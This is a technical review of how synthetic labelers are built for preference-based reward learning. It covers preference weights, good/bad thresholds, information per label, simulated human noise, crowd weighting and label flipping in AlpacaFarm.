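Kim and Choi draw populations of 12 and 100 users. When users differ only in preferred speed, their targets are spread uniformly over a fixed range. When users have two targets, the program draws only combinations that the robot can reach. For the HalfCheetah, this rules out high speed with low energy use and low speed with high energy use, because the policies that generated the data rarely produced either combination. Populations built from preference weights don't need such a rule, because weights only set how much one thing is worth in terms of another, and some behaviour will always score best.

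Leaving out impossible targets makes the results easier to interpret, since any dissatisfied user is then one the method failed to serve. But it also excludes users who surely exist, such as those who want a fast robot that uses hardly any energy. They would still prefer some of the possible compromises to others.

The segments also have to vary enough to distinguish users with different preferences. If every segment shows steady movement at less than 4 metres per second, users with targets of 4 and 5 will both choose the faster segment in every pair, so their labels will be identical. Kim and Choi found that public datasets did not cover a wide enough range of movement, so they made their own. For each setting, they trained ten policies with rewards for different speeds and collected movement from nine stages of each policy's training.

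### When different weights give the same labels

Labelers with different preference weights can also produce nearly the same labels. If all three descriptors of a segment equal 0.6, every labeler gives it a score of 0.6, because the weights sum to 1. The weights affect a segment's score only when its descriptors differ. If segments that score high on one descriptor tend to score high on the others, labelers will mostly agree, whatever their weights.

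A simplified case shows how strong this effect is. Assume that the three descriptors vary equally across the segments and that every two of them have the same correlation $\rho$. Take two labelers with weights $w$ and $v$ whose squared weights have the same sum. The correlation between their scores is then

$$r = \frac{\rho + (1-\rho)\, w \cdot v}{\rho + (1-\rho)\, w \cdot w}$$

For the efficiency labeler and the regularity labeler, $w \cdot v = 0.18$ and $w \cdot w = 0.54$. If the scores also follow bell curves, the two labelers choose different segments in a fraction $\arccos(r)/\pi$ of random pairs.

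| Correlation between descriptors | Correlation between the labelers' scores | Pairs on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.16 | 55% |
| 0 | 0.33 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 13% |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 6% |

The weights are the same in every row. Two labelers with almost opposite priorities disagree on one pair in sixteen when the descriptors are strongly correlated, and on more than half when the descriptors trade off against each other. The disagreement rates are the same for good/bad labels if the threshold is at both labelers' average score.

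A descriptor that hardly varies has a similar effect. If nearly every segment in the pool has a stability of about 0.9, a labeler with a high weight on stability gives nearly all of them similar scores, so most of its comparisons depend on its small weights for the other descriptors.

The experiment with Alice and Bob may partly show this. Bob's new weights were much closer to Alice's in direction, and his labels agreed with hers noticeably more often, but the reward model trained on his labels became only 2.2% more accurate on Alice's pairs. One possible explanation is that correct responses are often coherent too, so a model trained on poorly chosen weights could already have ranked many responses as Alice would. Min and colleagues don't test this.

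The correlations in Kim and colleagues' robot data are unknown. Random behaviour makes up a fifth of their pool, and middling and expert behaviour two fifths each. A robot that is falling over probably scores badly on both stability and gait regularity, while an expert scores well on both, so the labelers would tend to agree. Energy efficiency could make them disagree if expert runners use more energy, but that depends on the missing formula. The labels must differ somewhat, because the method groups labelers with similar weights from their labels alone. Kim and colleagues report the weights but not how often the labelers disagree. They could have measured this before training by having all 30 programs label the same few hundred segments and counting the differences.

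## How does a segment become good or bad?

A synthetic labeler calls a segment "good" if the segment's score is above a threshold and "bad" otherwise. The threshold affects how often the labeler answers "good" and how much a learner can infer from each answer.

### From recorded movement to a label

Kim and colleagues produce each label in four steps.

1. They start from their pool of random, medium and expert movement, mixed 1:2:2, which comes from D4RL, a public collection of data for offline reinforcement learning.
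2. They cut segments of 50 steps from this pool and draw a separate random sample for each labeler. A sample of 50 segments will contain about 10 from the random data and 20 from each of the others.
3. A program computes each segment's descriptors $\phi(\sigma)$ and combines them with the labeler's preference weights $w$ into the score $w \cdot \phi(\sigma)$.
4. The labeler compares the score with a threshold $\eta$, which is 0.5 for all labelers:

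$$y(\sigma) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (good)} & \text{if } w \cdot \phi(\sigma) > \eta \\ 0 \text{ (bad)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An invented example shows what the last step discards. Labeler A is the efficiency labeler from before, with weights of 0.7 for energy efficiency, 0.2 for stability and 0.1 for gait regularity. Labeler B is the regularity labeler, with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Labeler C has weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so efficiency and regularity count equally. The table lists the descriptors in the same order.

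| Segment | Descriptors | A's score | B's score | C's score | Who says "good" at 0.5 | Who says "good" at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.56 | A and C | A |
| S2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.58 | B and C | B |
| S3 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | A, B and C | nobody |

C ranks S3 first, S2 second and S1 last, but at a threshold of 0.5 it labels all three good, so the ranking is lost. A learner with only these three labels could fit them by giving everything a high reward, and the robot would then have no reason to prefer one movement to another. At 0.65, C labels all three bad, which also loses the ranking. Only a threshold between 0.56 and 0.60 would give the segments different labels.

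A's ranking is S1, S3, S2, but its labels keep only part of that order at either threshold. A threshold of 0.5 separates S2 from the other two segments, and a threshold of 0.65 separates S1 from the other two.

The labels also don't show how far a score is from the threshold. If one policy's segments all scored 0.55 and another's all scored 0.95, both policies would get only "good" labels. Kim and colleagues evaluate policies by the score, so the second would count as far more satisfying. A learner can only find the better policy by extrapolating from the differences between bad and good segments.

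### What a learner can infer about the labeler

The preference weights sum to 1, which allows a useful rearrangement. Write $\mathbf{1}$ for the vector (1, 1, 1). Then $w \cdot \mathbf{1} = 1$, and so

$$w \cdot \phi > \eta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w \cdot \phi - \eta\,(w \cdot \mathbf{1}) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w \cdot (\phi - \eta \mathbf{1}) > 0$$

For S1 and a threshold of 0.5, the vector in the last bracket is (0.4, 0.1, −0.3). A labeler therefore calls S1 good exactly when

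$$0.4\,w_1 + 0.1\,w_2 - 0.3\,w_3 > 0$$

Setting the left-hand side to zero gives the equation of a straight line across the triangle of possible weights. The line separates labelers who call the segment "good" from those who call it "bad". Someone who knows the descriptors and the threshold, but not the labeler's weights, can use each label to rule out one side.

The line for S1 cuts off 32% of the triangle's area, at the corner where regularity has most of the weight. The line for S2 cuts off 33%, at the efficiency corner. The lines don't cross inside the triangle, so they divide it into three regions. A lies in the efficiency region, B in the regularity region, and C in the remaining 35% between them. No labeler can call both segments bad at this threshold.

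S3 doesn't distinguish labelers, because its three descriptors are equal and every labeler gives it the same score. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 changes it from good to bad for all of them. More generally, every labeler rates a segment good if all its descriptors exceed the threshold and bad if they all fall below it. Labelers can disagree only about a segment with descriptors on both sides of the threshold.

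The same geometry limits how much a long list of labels can add. Fifty lines can divide a plane into at most 1,276 regions, so 50 error-free labels can at best narrow the weights down to one of 1,276 regions. That is about 10 bits of information, although 50 yes-or-no answers could carry 50 bits. Doubling to 100 labels raises the limit to 5,051 regions, or about 12 bits. Most later labels only confirm what a learner could have worked out from the earlier ones.

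This calculation favours the learner, because it assumes that the learner is given the descriptors. Kim and colleagues give them to two of the methods they compare with their own. One of these estimates each labeler's weights by fitting a separate logistic regression to its labels, which is a statistical way of finding the region. Their own method does not receive the descriptors, so it must also learn which features of the movement matter, and later labels may help it more than the count of regions suggests.

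### Where to put the threshold

A labeler that nearly always gives the same answer is a poor source of information. Binary entropy measures this. If a labeler calls a fraction $p$ of segments good, the average information in a label is at most

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, when half the segments are good, and the value falls to 0 when all of them are good or all are bad.

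In this invented example, a labeler's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The last column shows how many labels would carry as much information as 50 labels from an evenly balanced set.

| Threshold | Share labeled good | Bits per label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 98% | 0.16 | 318 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.63 | 79 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 1.00 | 50 |
| 0.65 | 31% | 0.89 | 56 |
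| 0.8 | 2% | 0.16 | 318 |

A moderate error in placing the threshold loses little information. At a threshold of 0.65, the labeler calls fewer than a third of the segments good, but each label still carries nearly 0.9 bits. The loss becomes serious only when one of the labels is rare.

#### One fixed threshold

A threshold that suits one labeler may be too high or too low for another. Suppose the segments in a pool average 0.4 on energy efficiency, 0.8 on stability and 0.5 on regularity. A labeler with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gives them an average score of 0.45, while one with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 gives them 0.73. If both labelers' scores have the spread shown in the table, then at a threshold of 0.5 the first labels 31% of segments good and the second labels 99% good. The second labeler's answers carry less than a tenth of a bit of information each, so a learner would find out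 much less about that labeler's preferences from the same number of labels.

Kim and colleagues use 0.5 for all 30 labelers and don't report what share of the labels were good. That share would be easy to compute and would help explain why a method does better for some labelers or robots than for others.

An even split between good and bad labels doesn't guarantee that the labels distinguish one labeler from another. Suppose all labelers call the random segments bad and the expert segments good, and disagree only about the medium ones. A labeler who likes half of the medium segments would call 60% of its sample good, which gives 0.97 bits per label. But only 20 of its 50 labels would depend on its preferences. The other 30 would still help a learner separate skilled from unskilled movement.

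A shared threshold also ignores that some people are stricter than others. In the worked example, C's labels at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.65 are opposite on every segment, although its weights are the same. Two people with identical priorities could disagree just as much if one were stricter. A method that groups people by their good/bad labels might then separate strict people from lenient ones, even if they would rank the robot's movements in the same order. The experiments of Kim and colleagues can't show whether this happens, because all their labelers are equally strict.

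#### Percentiles

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses a synthetic labeler that rates segments from 1 to 5 by their average reward per step. The boundaries between ratings are the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles of this average across a set of segments, so each rating covers a fifth of the set. With two classes, the same method would put the threshold at the median and label half of the segments good.

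Using the median as the threshold avoids one-sided labels, but it makes "good" depend on which segments are in the pool. Removing the random data from Kim and colleagues' pool would raise the median and change some segments from good to bad, even though the movement and the labeler stayed the same. Giving each labeler its own median would also remove any difference in strictness between labelers.

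The classes are about equal in size only if the labels follow the scores closely. Baur and colleagues draw each rating at random, with probabilities from a logistic curve around the boundaries. Under their formula, the balance between classes depends on the scale of the rewards. They say the classes are roughly balanced, but if the average rewards were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest and highest ratings would each make up about 43% of the labels, and the three in the middle about 5% each. Rewards spread over a much wider range would give classes of nearly equal size.

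#### Equal steps in reward

Another option is to make every class cover an equally wide range of reward. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, a synthetic labeler rates segments from 1 to 10. The researchers first collect a calibration set of segments and compute each one's return, the sum of its rewards with later rewards counting slightly less. They then divide the range from the lowest to the highest return into ten bins of equal width.

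The number of segments in each class now depends on how the returns are distributed. If nearly all segments have returns between 0 and 50 but one reaches 100, each bin is 10 points wide and almost every segment gets a rating of 5 or lower. The researchers limit this problem by taking segments from 20 stages of training, so the set includes both poor and skilled behaviour.

Equal bins have an advantage when the learner treats ratings as numbers, as the reward model in this study does by predicting the rating directly. The difference between a 3 and a 4 covers the same range of return as the difference between an 8 and a 9. The distance between percentile boundaries varies with how crowded the scores are. Baur and colleagues therefore treat ratings as ordered categories, which lets the learner work with unevenly spaced boundaries. They argue that people probably don't space their own boundaries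 evenly either.

White and colleagues also space the boundaries evenly, but over the maximum possible range of reward for a segment. This method needs no calibration set, and the boundaries stay the same throughout training. For example, if a segment can earn between 0 and 50 points, the threshold between two classes is 25. A robot that has just started to learn may never reach 25, so its segments would all be bad at first and all be good later, when it moves well.

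White and colleagues report a related problem with ratings in general. Very long training can make the classes very uneven, which can harm the learned reward. The labeler in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* can update its bins as new behaviour arrives, which keeps the ratings spread out. But a segment that earned an 8 early in training might earn only a 5 later, and a learner that keeps both ratings would have to fit contradictory labels. Fixed boundaries avoid the contradiction but make the labels less informative. Kim and colleagues don't face this choice, because their pool of segments never changes.

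#### More than two classes

Adding classes preserves more of the ranking. With boundaries at 0.57 and 0.59, labeler C would put each of its three segments in a different class.

More classes don't always help. White and colleagues trained a simulated walker on 1,000 synthetic labels and a four-legged robot on 2,000. The walker did better with more classes, and with five or six it did better than with pairwise labels. The four-legged robot did better with two or three classes than with pairwise labels, but did worse when they added more classes. The researchers suspect that their evenly spaced boundaries caused the decline. This is plausible, since they didn't try to find better boundaries for either robot.

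White and colleagues also had one of the researchers rate clips of a simulated cheetah using between two and eight classes, with three training runs for each number. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. They attribute the drop at eight to the difficulty of giving so many classes a clear meaning and using them consistently. An error-free synthetic labeler has no such difficulty, so experiments with one could make a fine rating scale look better than it would be with people.

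### Judging one segment or comparing two

The rearranged formula shows that a good/bad label is a comparison in disguise. The condition $w \cdot (\phi - \eta\mathbf{1}) > 0$ means that the labeler prefers the segment to an imaginary one whose descriptors all equal the threshold. A pairwise label replaces the imaginary segment with a real one:

$$w \cdot \big(\phi(\sigma^1) - \phi(\sigma^2)\big) > 0$$

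This condition also divides the triangle with a line, unless one segment is at least as good as the other on every descriptor. It has no threshold, so a strict labeler and a lenient one with the same weights give the same answers. A prefers S1 to S3, while B and C prefer S3.

The next table shows how much of the triangle is still possible for each labeler after three good/bad labels and after comparisons of all three pairs.

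| Labeler | Good/bad labels at 0.5 | Good/bad labels at 0.65 | Three comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 30% | 43% |
| B | 32% | 26% | 38% |
| C | 35% | 44% | 10% |

Comparisons work much better for C, because they preserve its ranking. For A and B, good/bad labels narrow down the possible weights slightly more. Averaged over the whole triangle, comparisons have only a small advantage on these segments. The three comparisons give 1.71 bits about the weights, while good/bad labels give 1.58 at 0.5 and 1.55 at 0.65.

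The number of possible questions differs much more, since 50 segments need 50 good/bad labels but can form 1,225 pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes that the number of pairs grows so quickly that labeling every pair in a large collection is infeasible. An error-free labeler doesn't have to see every pair, because a learner can infer that S3 beats S1 from the answers that S3 beats S2 and S2 beats S1. But fully ordering 50 segments can still require at least 215 comparisons.

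Good/bad labels rank many of those pairs indirectly, because any good segment beats any bad one. If 25 of the 50 segments are good, the labels rank 25 × 25 = 625 of the 1,225 pairs. If 45 are good, they rank only 225. The labels never rank two segments on the same side of the threshold, and White and colleagues accept that their method therefore learns a less refined reward. They suggest starting with ratings to learn quickly what is good in general, then using comparisons for the finer differences.

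*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* leaves out pairs of segments whose returns differ by less than a tenth of the standard deviation. If returns are normally distributed, this removes about 6% of random pairs. People would probably find these pairs the hardest to judge, so leaving them out makes pairwise labeling look somewhat easier than it is.

People also rate single segments faster than they compare pairs. White and colleagues had 20 participants spend 30 minutes rating clips of one to two seconds as good or bad, and another 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. An evenly balanced comparison carries at most 1 bit, so at those speeds a good/bad label needs to carry 0.62 bits to provide as much information per minute. It can carry at least that much when between about 15% and 85% of segments are good. These figures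 are maximums, and errors would reduce the information in both formats.

Training results are mixed on whether comparisons or ratings produce better policies. Baur and colleagues trained a learner on synthetic comparisons or on the same number of five-class ratings. Comparisons led to better policies in three simple grid worlds, and ratings did better in three control tasks. The largest gap was in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward, the policy trained on 256 ratings scored 99 and the one trained on 256 comparisons scored only 74. But in a second experiment, with newly tuned training settings, 64 comparisons were enough to score 98, so the label format alone can't explain the gap in the first experiment.

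Evidence from language models suggests that comparisons help most when labels are scarce. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained one reward model on paired preferences and another on yes-or-no feedback about responses from separate conversations. The model trained on pairs was better at ranking pairs of responses, but its lead shrank as the number of samples grew and became marginal above 100,000. Kim and colleagues' main comparison uses only 1,500 to 3,000 labels per robot for a whole population. If the same pattern holds for robots, which nobody has shown, the choice of format could make a clear difference with that few labels.

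### What theory proves about binary feedback

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, prove that good/bad labels can work badly when segments are long. They divide each run of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments, and the learner gets one label per segment. The label is random, and its probability of being "good" is the logistic function of the segment's total true reward. Each step's reward is between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$.

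They measure performance by regret, which is the expected reward that the learner loses over all its runs because it didn't follow the best policy from the start. For their algorithm, they prove an upper limit on regret that contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

There is also a proof that no algorithm can avoid nearly the same exponential factor on some tasks once the number of runs is large enough. The upper limit applies whether or not the learner knows in advance how its actions affect the environment, but it contains extra terms if the learner has to find out.

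In their experiments, a run has 100 steps and $r_{\max}$ is 0.5. The factor is then about 70 billion with one segment per run, 148 with five segments and 3.5 with twenty. It is part of a worst-case limit and doesn't predict the regret on a particular task. But regret also rose steeply in the experiments, on a task with nine states and five actions, as the researchers reduced the number of segments from 20 to 1.

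This happens because the logistic curve is steep around zero and almost flat far from it. Suppose one segment has a total reward of 10 and another has 9. The labeler calls the first good with a probability of 99.995% and the second with a probability of 99.988%. A learner would need tens of thousands of labels to detect the difference. Longer segments can accumulate larger totals, which pushes the labels further into the flat part of the curve. Du and colleagues don't study pairwise comparisons, but the usual formula for them depends only on the difference between the two totals, so segments with similar totals always fall on the steep part of the curve. In this example the difference is 1, and the labeler would choose the better segment 73% of the time.

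Du and colleagues prove that the number of segments hardly affects regret if the labeler reports each segment's total reward, with some random noise, instead of a good/bad label. The exponential loss therefore comes from reducing the total to one bit. Dividing a run more finely gives the learner more observations, but each covers a smaller part of the run, and the two effects cancel when the learner estimates the reward of the whole run.

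Their theorems don't apply directly to the labelers of Kim and colleagues. The theorems cover a learner that has one labeler and explores a small environment with a finite number of states, and they use totals over a segment. Kim and colleagues' descriptors stay between 0 and 1 however long the segment is, so longer segments don't automatically push the score away from the threshold.

In one respect, an error-free threshold gives a learner less information than the labels in the theorems. A labeler with a logistic curve would call a segment that scores 10 good slightly more often than one that scores 9, so a learner could find out which is better from enough repeated labels. A labeler with a fixed threshold of 0.5 calls segments that score 0.8 and 0.9 good every time, so repeated labels never reveal the difference.

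## How are human errors imitated?

A program imitates human error by computing labels from the hidden reward model and then changing some of them by a fixed rule, which determines how many labels change and on which segments. Learners perform much better with some changes than with others.

Early synthetic labels contained no errors. Christiano and colleagues put their assumption that one answer in ten is random into the formula that their learner fits, not into the labels. Under the assumption, the predicted probability for a pair becomes

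$$0.9 \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}} + 0.05$$

which always lies between 5% and 95%. A label that contradicts the learned model then adds at most $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$ to the loss, however large the difference in predicted reward. Without the assumption, the penalty would keep growing with the difference, so a single slip could distort the model. The runs with the oracle couldn't test this protection, because the oracle never slipped.

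### Five simulated teachers

Lee and colleagues put the errors into the labels themselves in 2021. Each of their teachers starts from the oracle and departs from it in one way. Let $r_t$ be the hidden reward at step $t$ of a segment with $H$ steps, let $R(\sigma)$ be the segment's total, and define a weighted total

$$R_\gamma(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t$$

in which a $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks the contribution of early steps.

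| Teacher | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses $\sigma^1$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\beta(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2))})$ | $\beta = 1$ |
| Myopic | Chooses the segment with the larger $R_\gamma$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
| Mistake | Reverses the oracle's answer with probability $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
| Skip | Discards the pair if both totals are below a limit | limit above 0 |
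| Equal | Answers "equally good" if the totals differ by less than a limit | limit above 0 |

The stochastic teacher errs mostly on close pairs. On the earlier walker pairs, it picks the worse segment 27% of the time when the totals differ by 1 point and less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5. The mistake teacher is wrong 10% of the time in both cases. The myopic teacher always gives the same answer to the same pair, but it favors later steps. In a 50-step segment, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight, so a stumble at the start hardly affects its choice.

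Lee and colleagues trained two learning algorithms with each teacher. One was an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, and the other was PEBBLE, a newer method that reuses old experience more efficiently. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four legs, pressing a button with a robot arm and sweeping an object into a hole. Both algorithms did fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal teachers but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. On the four-legged robot, the skip and equal teachers led to better policies than the oracle did.

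An oracle has to pick a winner even when two segments are almost equal, and the learner then increases the difference between their predicted rewards. A tie instead makes the learner predict equal rewards, which is nearly true. Lee and colleagues count ties and skipped pairs as correct labels, so only some of the five departures are errors in the ordinary sense.

### From pairs to single segments

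All five rules have to change when the labeler judges one segment at a time, so Kim and colleagues compare the segment's score $s$ with the threshold of 0.5 instead of comparing two totals. For each label, their program picks one of the five rules at random with equal probability. They use two levels of noise.

| Rule | Effect on a label | Milder level | Stronger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | "Good" with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\beta(s - 0.5)})$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
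| Myopic | Recomputes the score with more weight on late steps, then applies the threshold | $\lambda = 0.90$ | $\lambda = 0.85$ |
| Mistake | Reverses the label with probability $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon = 0.10$ | $\epsilon = 0.20$ |
| Skip | Removes the label with probability $p$ | $p = 0.10$ | $p = 0.25$ |
| Equal | Replaces the label with 0.5 if $s$ is within $\delta$ of the threshold | $\delta = 0.10$ | $\delta = 0.20$ |
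| Labels altered in total | | 16% | 28% |

The mistake rule carries over unchanged. For the myopic rule, step $t$ of a segment with $T$ steps gets the weight

$$u_t = \frac{\lambda^{T-t}}{\sum_{t'=1}^{T} \lambda^{T-t'}}$$

and the program computes the descriptors from these weighted steps. At the stronger level, the last ten of 50 steps carry about 80% of the weight. On the walker those ten steps last 0.08 seconds, which is probably too short to show whether a gait is regular.

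The skip rule differs from the one in *B-Pref*, where a teacher skips a pair because both segments are poor. Here the program deletes labels at random. Even at the stronger level, this removes only 5% of labels (a fifth of 25%), so a labeler who judged 50 segments loses two or three.

The equal rule can make a label more informative. In the earlier example, where scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, an ordinary good/bad label carries 0.63 bits. If the labeler can also answer 0.5 for scores within 0.1 of the threshold, its answer carries 1.13 bits, because it also identifies borderline segments. With the wider band used at the stronger level, the answer carries only 0.65 bits.

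### Nearly a coin flip

The stochastic rule is much harsher than its setting suggests. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the difference $s - 0.5$ is never larger than 0.5 in either direction. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of "good" therefore stays between

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{0.5}} = 0.38 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.5}} = 0.62$$

A segment that is perfect on every descriptor still has a 38% chance of being called bad. At the stronger level, with $\beta = 0.5$, the range of probabilities for "good" narrows to 0.44–0.56. The next table gives the probability of "good" for a borderline segment, for the slow, efficient movement that the efficiency labeler scored at 0.77, and for a perfect segment.

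| $\beta$ | Score 0.55 | Score 0.77 | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 53% | 56% |
| 1 | 51% | 57% | 62% |
| 10 | 62% | 94% | 99% |
| 50 | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |

Labels this random carry almost no information. Even if every segment scored either 0 or 1, a label from the rule with $\beta = 1$ would carry at most 0.044 bits, so it would take about 23 of them to provide as much information as one error-free label.

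Kim and colleagues don't break down the 16% and 28% by rule, but we can estimate the breakdown from the settings. The stochastic rule changes 38% to 50% of the labels it applies to at the milder level, and 44% to 50% at the stronger one. The mistake and skip rules change known fractions, and the rest must come from the other two rules. If removed labels count as altered, the shares of all labels are as follows.

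| Rule | Milder level | Stronger level |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 7.6–10% | 8.8–10% |
| Mistake | 2% | 4% |
| Skip | 2% | 5% |
| Equal and myopic together | 2–4.4% | 9–10.2% |
| Total | 16% | 28% |

The stochastic rule causes about half or more of the altered labels at the milder level, and it can add few more at the stronger level. The share of altered labels rises from 16% to 28%, but stochastic answers and mistakes together account for at most about 3 of those 12 percentage points. Most of the rest probably comes from ties and deletions, since the myopic setting barely changes. Ties and deletions did little harm in *B-Pref*, so the stronger level may be only slightly harder for a learner than the milder one, although it alters nearly twice as many labels.

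### Giving the noise a scale

The same $\beta = 1$ produced a fairly reliable teacher for the walker pairs and a nearly random one here, because $\beta$ multiplies a difference in reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the labels as doubling $\beta$, so the reader can't interpret $\beta$ without knowing how large the differences are. Lee and colleagues apply it to rewards summed over a whole segment, which can differ by many points, while Kim and colleagues apply it to a score that can't be more than half a point from the threshold.

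*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) solves this problem by fixing the amount of noise first. The researchers test a method that learns from preferences over imagined outcomes on setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and controlling traffic. The original rewards have very different scales. One insulin reward subtracts ten trillion points if the patient dies, while a pandemic reward subtracts a tenth of a point for a step at the strictest lockdown level. The researchers fit a version of each true reward that can score imagined outcomes, then multiply it by a constant so that the mean preference probability is 0.9 on a fixed set of trajectories.

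One could likewise choose $\beta$ for good/bad labels so that the labeler gives the error-free answer 90% of the time on average. For the bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, $\beta$ would need to be about 33. With $\beta = 1$, the stochastic rule would give the wrong answer 47% of the time on that pool.

Matching an average error rate doesn't determine the error rate on the learner's queries. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set the scale on trajectories from the simulator, but their learner queries imagined outcomes, selecting the pairs on which its current reward models' predictions differ most. If the outcomes in those pairs tend to be close in value, more than one label in ten will be wrong. Reporting the share of wrong labels among the queries would show whether this happens, and that share is easy to count with a synthetic labeler.

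### Unreliable people and people who disagree

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) simulates crowds of 7, 11 or 15 users. The users share one true reward, which makes their errors easier to correct, but they differ in reliability. Each user gets a random $\beta$ between 0.1 and 10, a $\gamma$ between 0.98 and 1, and a mistake rate of up to 20%. The researchers chose these ranges to give most users an error rate between 15% and 40%, close to the range an earlier study found in people.

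Every user labels every pair, and the program combines the answers into one label. A majority vote treats all users alike, which wastes information if some are much more accurate than others. Suppose one user is wrong 10% of the time and two are wrong 40% of the time. The majority is right on 79% of pairs, which is worse than the best user alone. Giving that user enough weight to overrule the other two raises this to 90%.

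The program has no correct answers from which to work out the weights, but it can infer them from how often users agree. Write each answer as +1 or −1, and let $p_i$ be the probability that user $i$ is right. If users err independently and both answers are equally common, the covariance between the answers of users $i$ and $j$ is

$$(2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

The answers of two users with 15% error have a covariance of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If one of them has 40% error instead, the covariance is only 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Reliable users can therefore be identified by how strongly their answers vary together. The spectral meta-learner, a method from 2014, weights users by the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix. These weights are roughly proportional to $2p_i - 1$, where $p_i$ is the probability that user $i$ answers correctly.

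Chhan and colleagues drew 100 random crowds of each size for a simulated walker. The weighted vote made fewer errors than the majority vote in about 90% of crowds, and in nearly all of them it also beat the best single user. Its error rate was usually 0 to 4 percentage points lower than the majority vote's, and the gap grew as users differed more in reliability. The researchers also trained agents with two crowds of 15. They chose one crowd because weighting cut its error rate by about 4 points, and its weighted labels led to higher true reward on all three robots tested. The benefit was small for the other crowd, where the two votes were about equally accurate.

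#### A minority in the crowd

Chhan and colleagues also simulated a crowd in which eleven users judged a hopping robot by forward speed and four judged it by height. They trained an agent for 25,000 steps on the average of the two rewards, then had the crowd compare 100 pairs of its trajectories. The weights split the users into their true groups, with a boundary near zero. In a larger crowd, with 110 users judging by speed and 40 by height, a clustering program found the two groups without being given the number of groups. Combining the labels within each group gave error rates of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority, measured against that group's reward.

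After 100,000 steps, the groups were no longer distinguishable. The agent had learned to serve both aims, so a trajectory that was good for one was usually good for the other, and the two groups gave the same answers. A method can therefore fail to find a minority because the segments don't show how the groups differ.

The weights can be used to identify a minority, but a program that used them to produce a single label for everyone would suppress that minority's preferences. Under a majority vote, the four users are already outvoted whenever the groups disagree. With negative weights, their votes for the higher jump would count as votes against it. This is sensible for users who are usually wrong, but these four answered correctly according to their own reward.

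Methods that clean labels for a single learner carry a similar risk. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses the mistake teacher from *B-Pref*, so every label that contradicts the true reward is an error. It measures the conflict between a label and the learned model's prediction as $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the labeler's choice. The conflict is 0.7 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for 1%. *RIME* keeps labels with little conflict, drops those above a limit that changes during training, and reverses those above a higher, fixed limit.

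With 11 users who want speed and four who want height, a model fitted to everyone's labels would give the minority's choice a probability of roughly 27% on contested pairs. That may be too high for the program to reverse the minority's labels. But if it drops some of them, the next model will favour speed more strongly, and the remaining minority labels will look more like errors. Cheng and colleagues designed their method for one true reward, so this concern applies to using it with users who disagree, not to their experiment.

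Records of who gave each label help to separate error from disagreement. Over many pairs, random mistakes would come from different users, while labels reflecting a minority preference would keep coming from the same people. A learner that isn't given these records can't use this pattern.

### Noise and variety in AlpacaFarm

For language models, Dubois and colleagues (2023) tested whether random errors or a variety of annotators matters more. They used a pool of 13 simulated annotators, made from three language models with different prompts. For training, they also replaced half of the labels with coin flips. Half of those flips matched the original label, so about 25% of all labels were reversed.

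The simulator was meant to reproduce over-optimisation, in which a model keeps gaining learned reward while its responses get worse. Over-optimisation occurred with human labels and with labels from the full simulator, but not with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. Developers who experimented with that prompt alone might have concluded that they could safely optimise for much longer.

The researchers then tested the effects of random label flips and multiple annotators separately. They generated many responses to each instruction, picked the one with the highest learned reward, and measured how often a judge preferred it to a fixed model's response. Without label flips, picking from more responses kept improving this win rate, whether the labels came from one annotator or 13. With label flips, the win rate eventually fell even with one annotator, and the effect was strongest with 13. Label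 flips therefore accounted for most of the over-optimisation.

Differences in preference may still be important despite this result. The annotators differed mainly in the underlying model and the wording of the prompt, and only two had instructions to prefer long or short responses. The researchers also chose 25% because it was the lowest flip rate they tried that caused over-optimisation, so the match with human data partly results from that choice.

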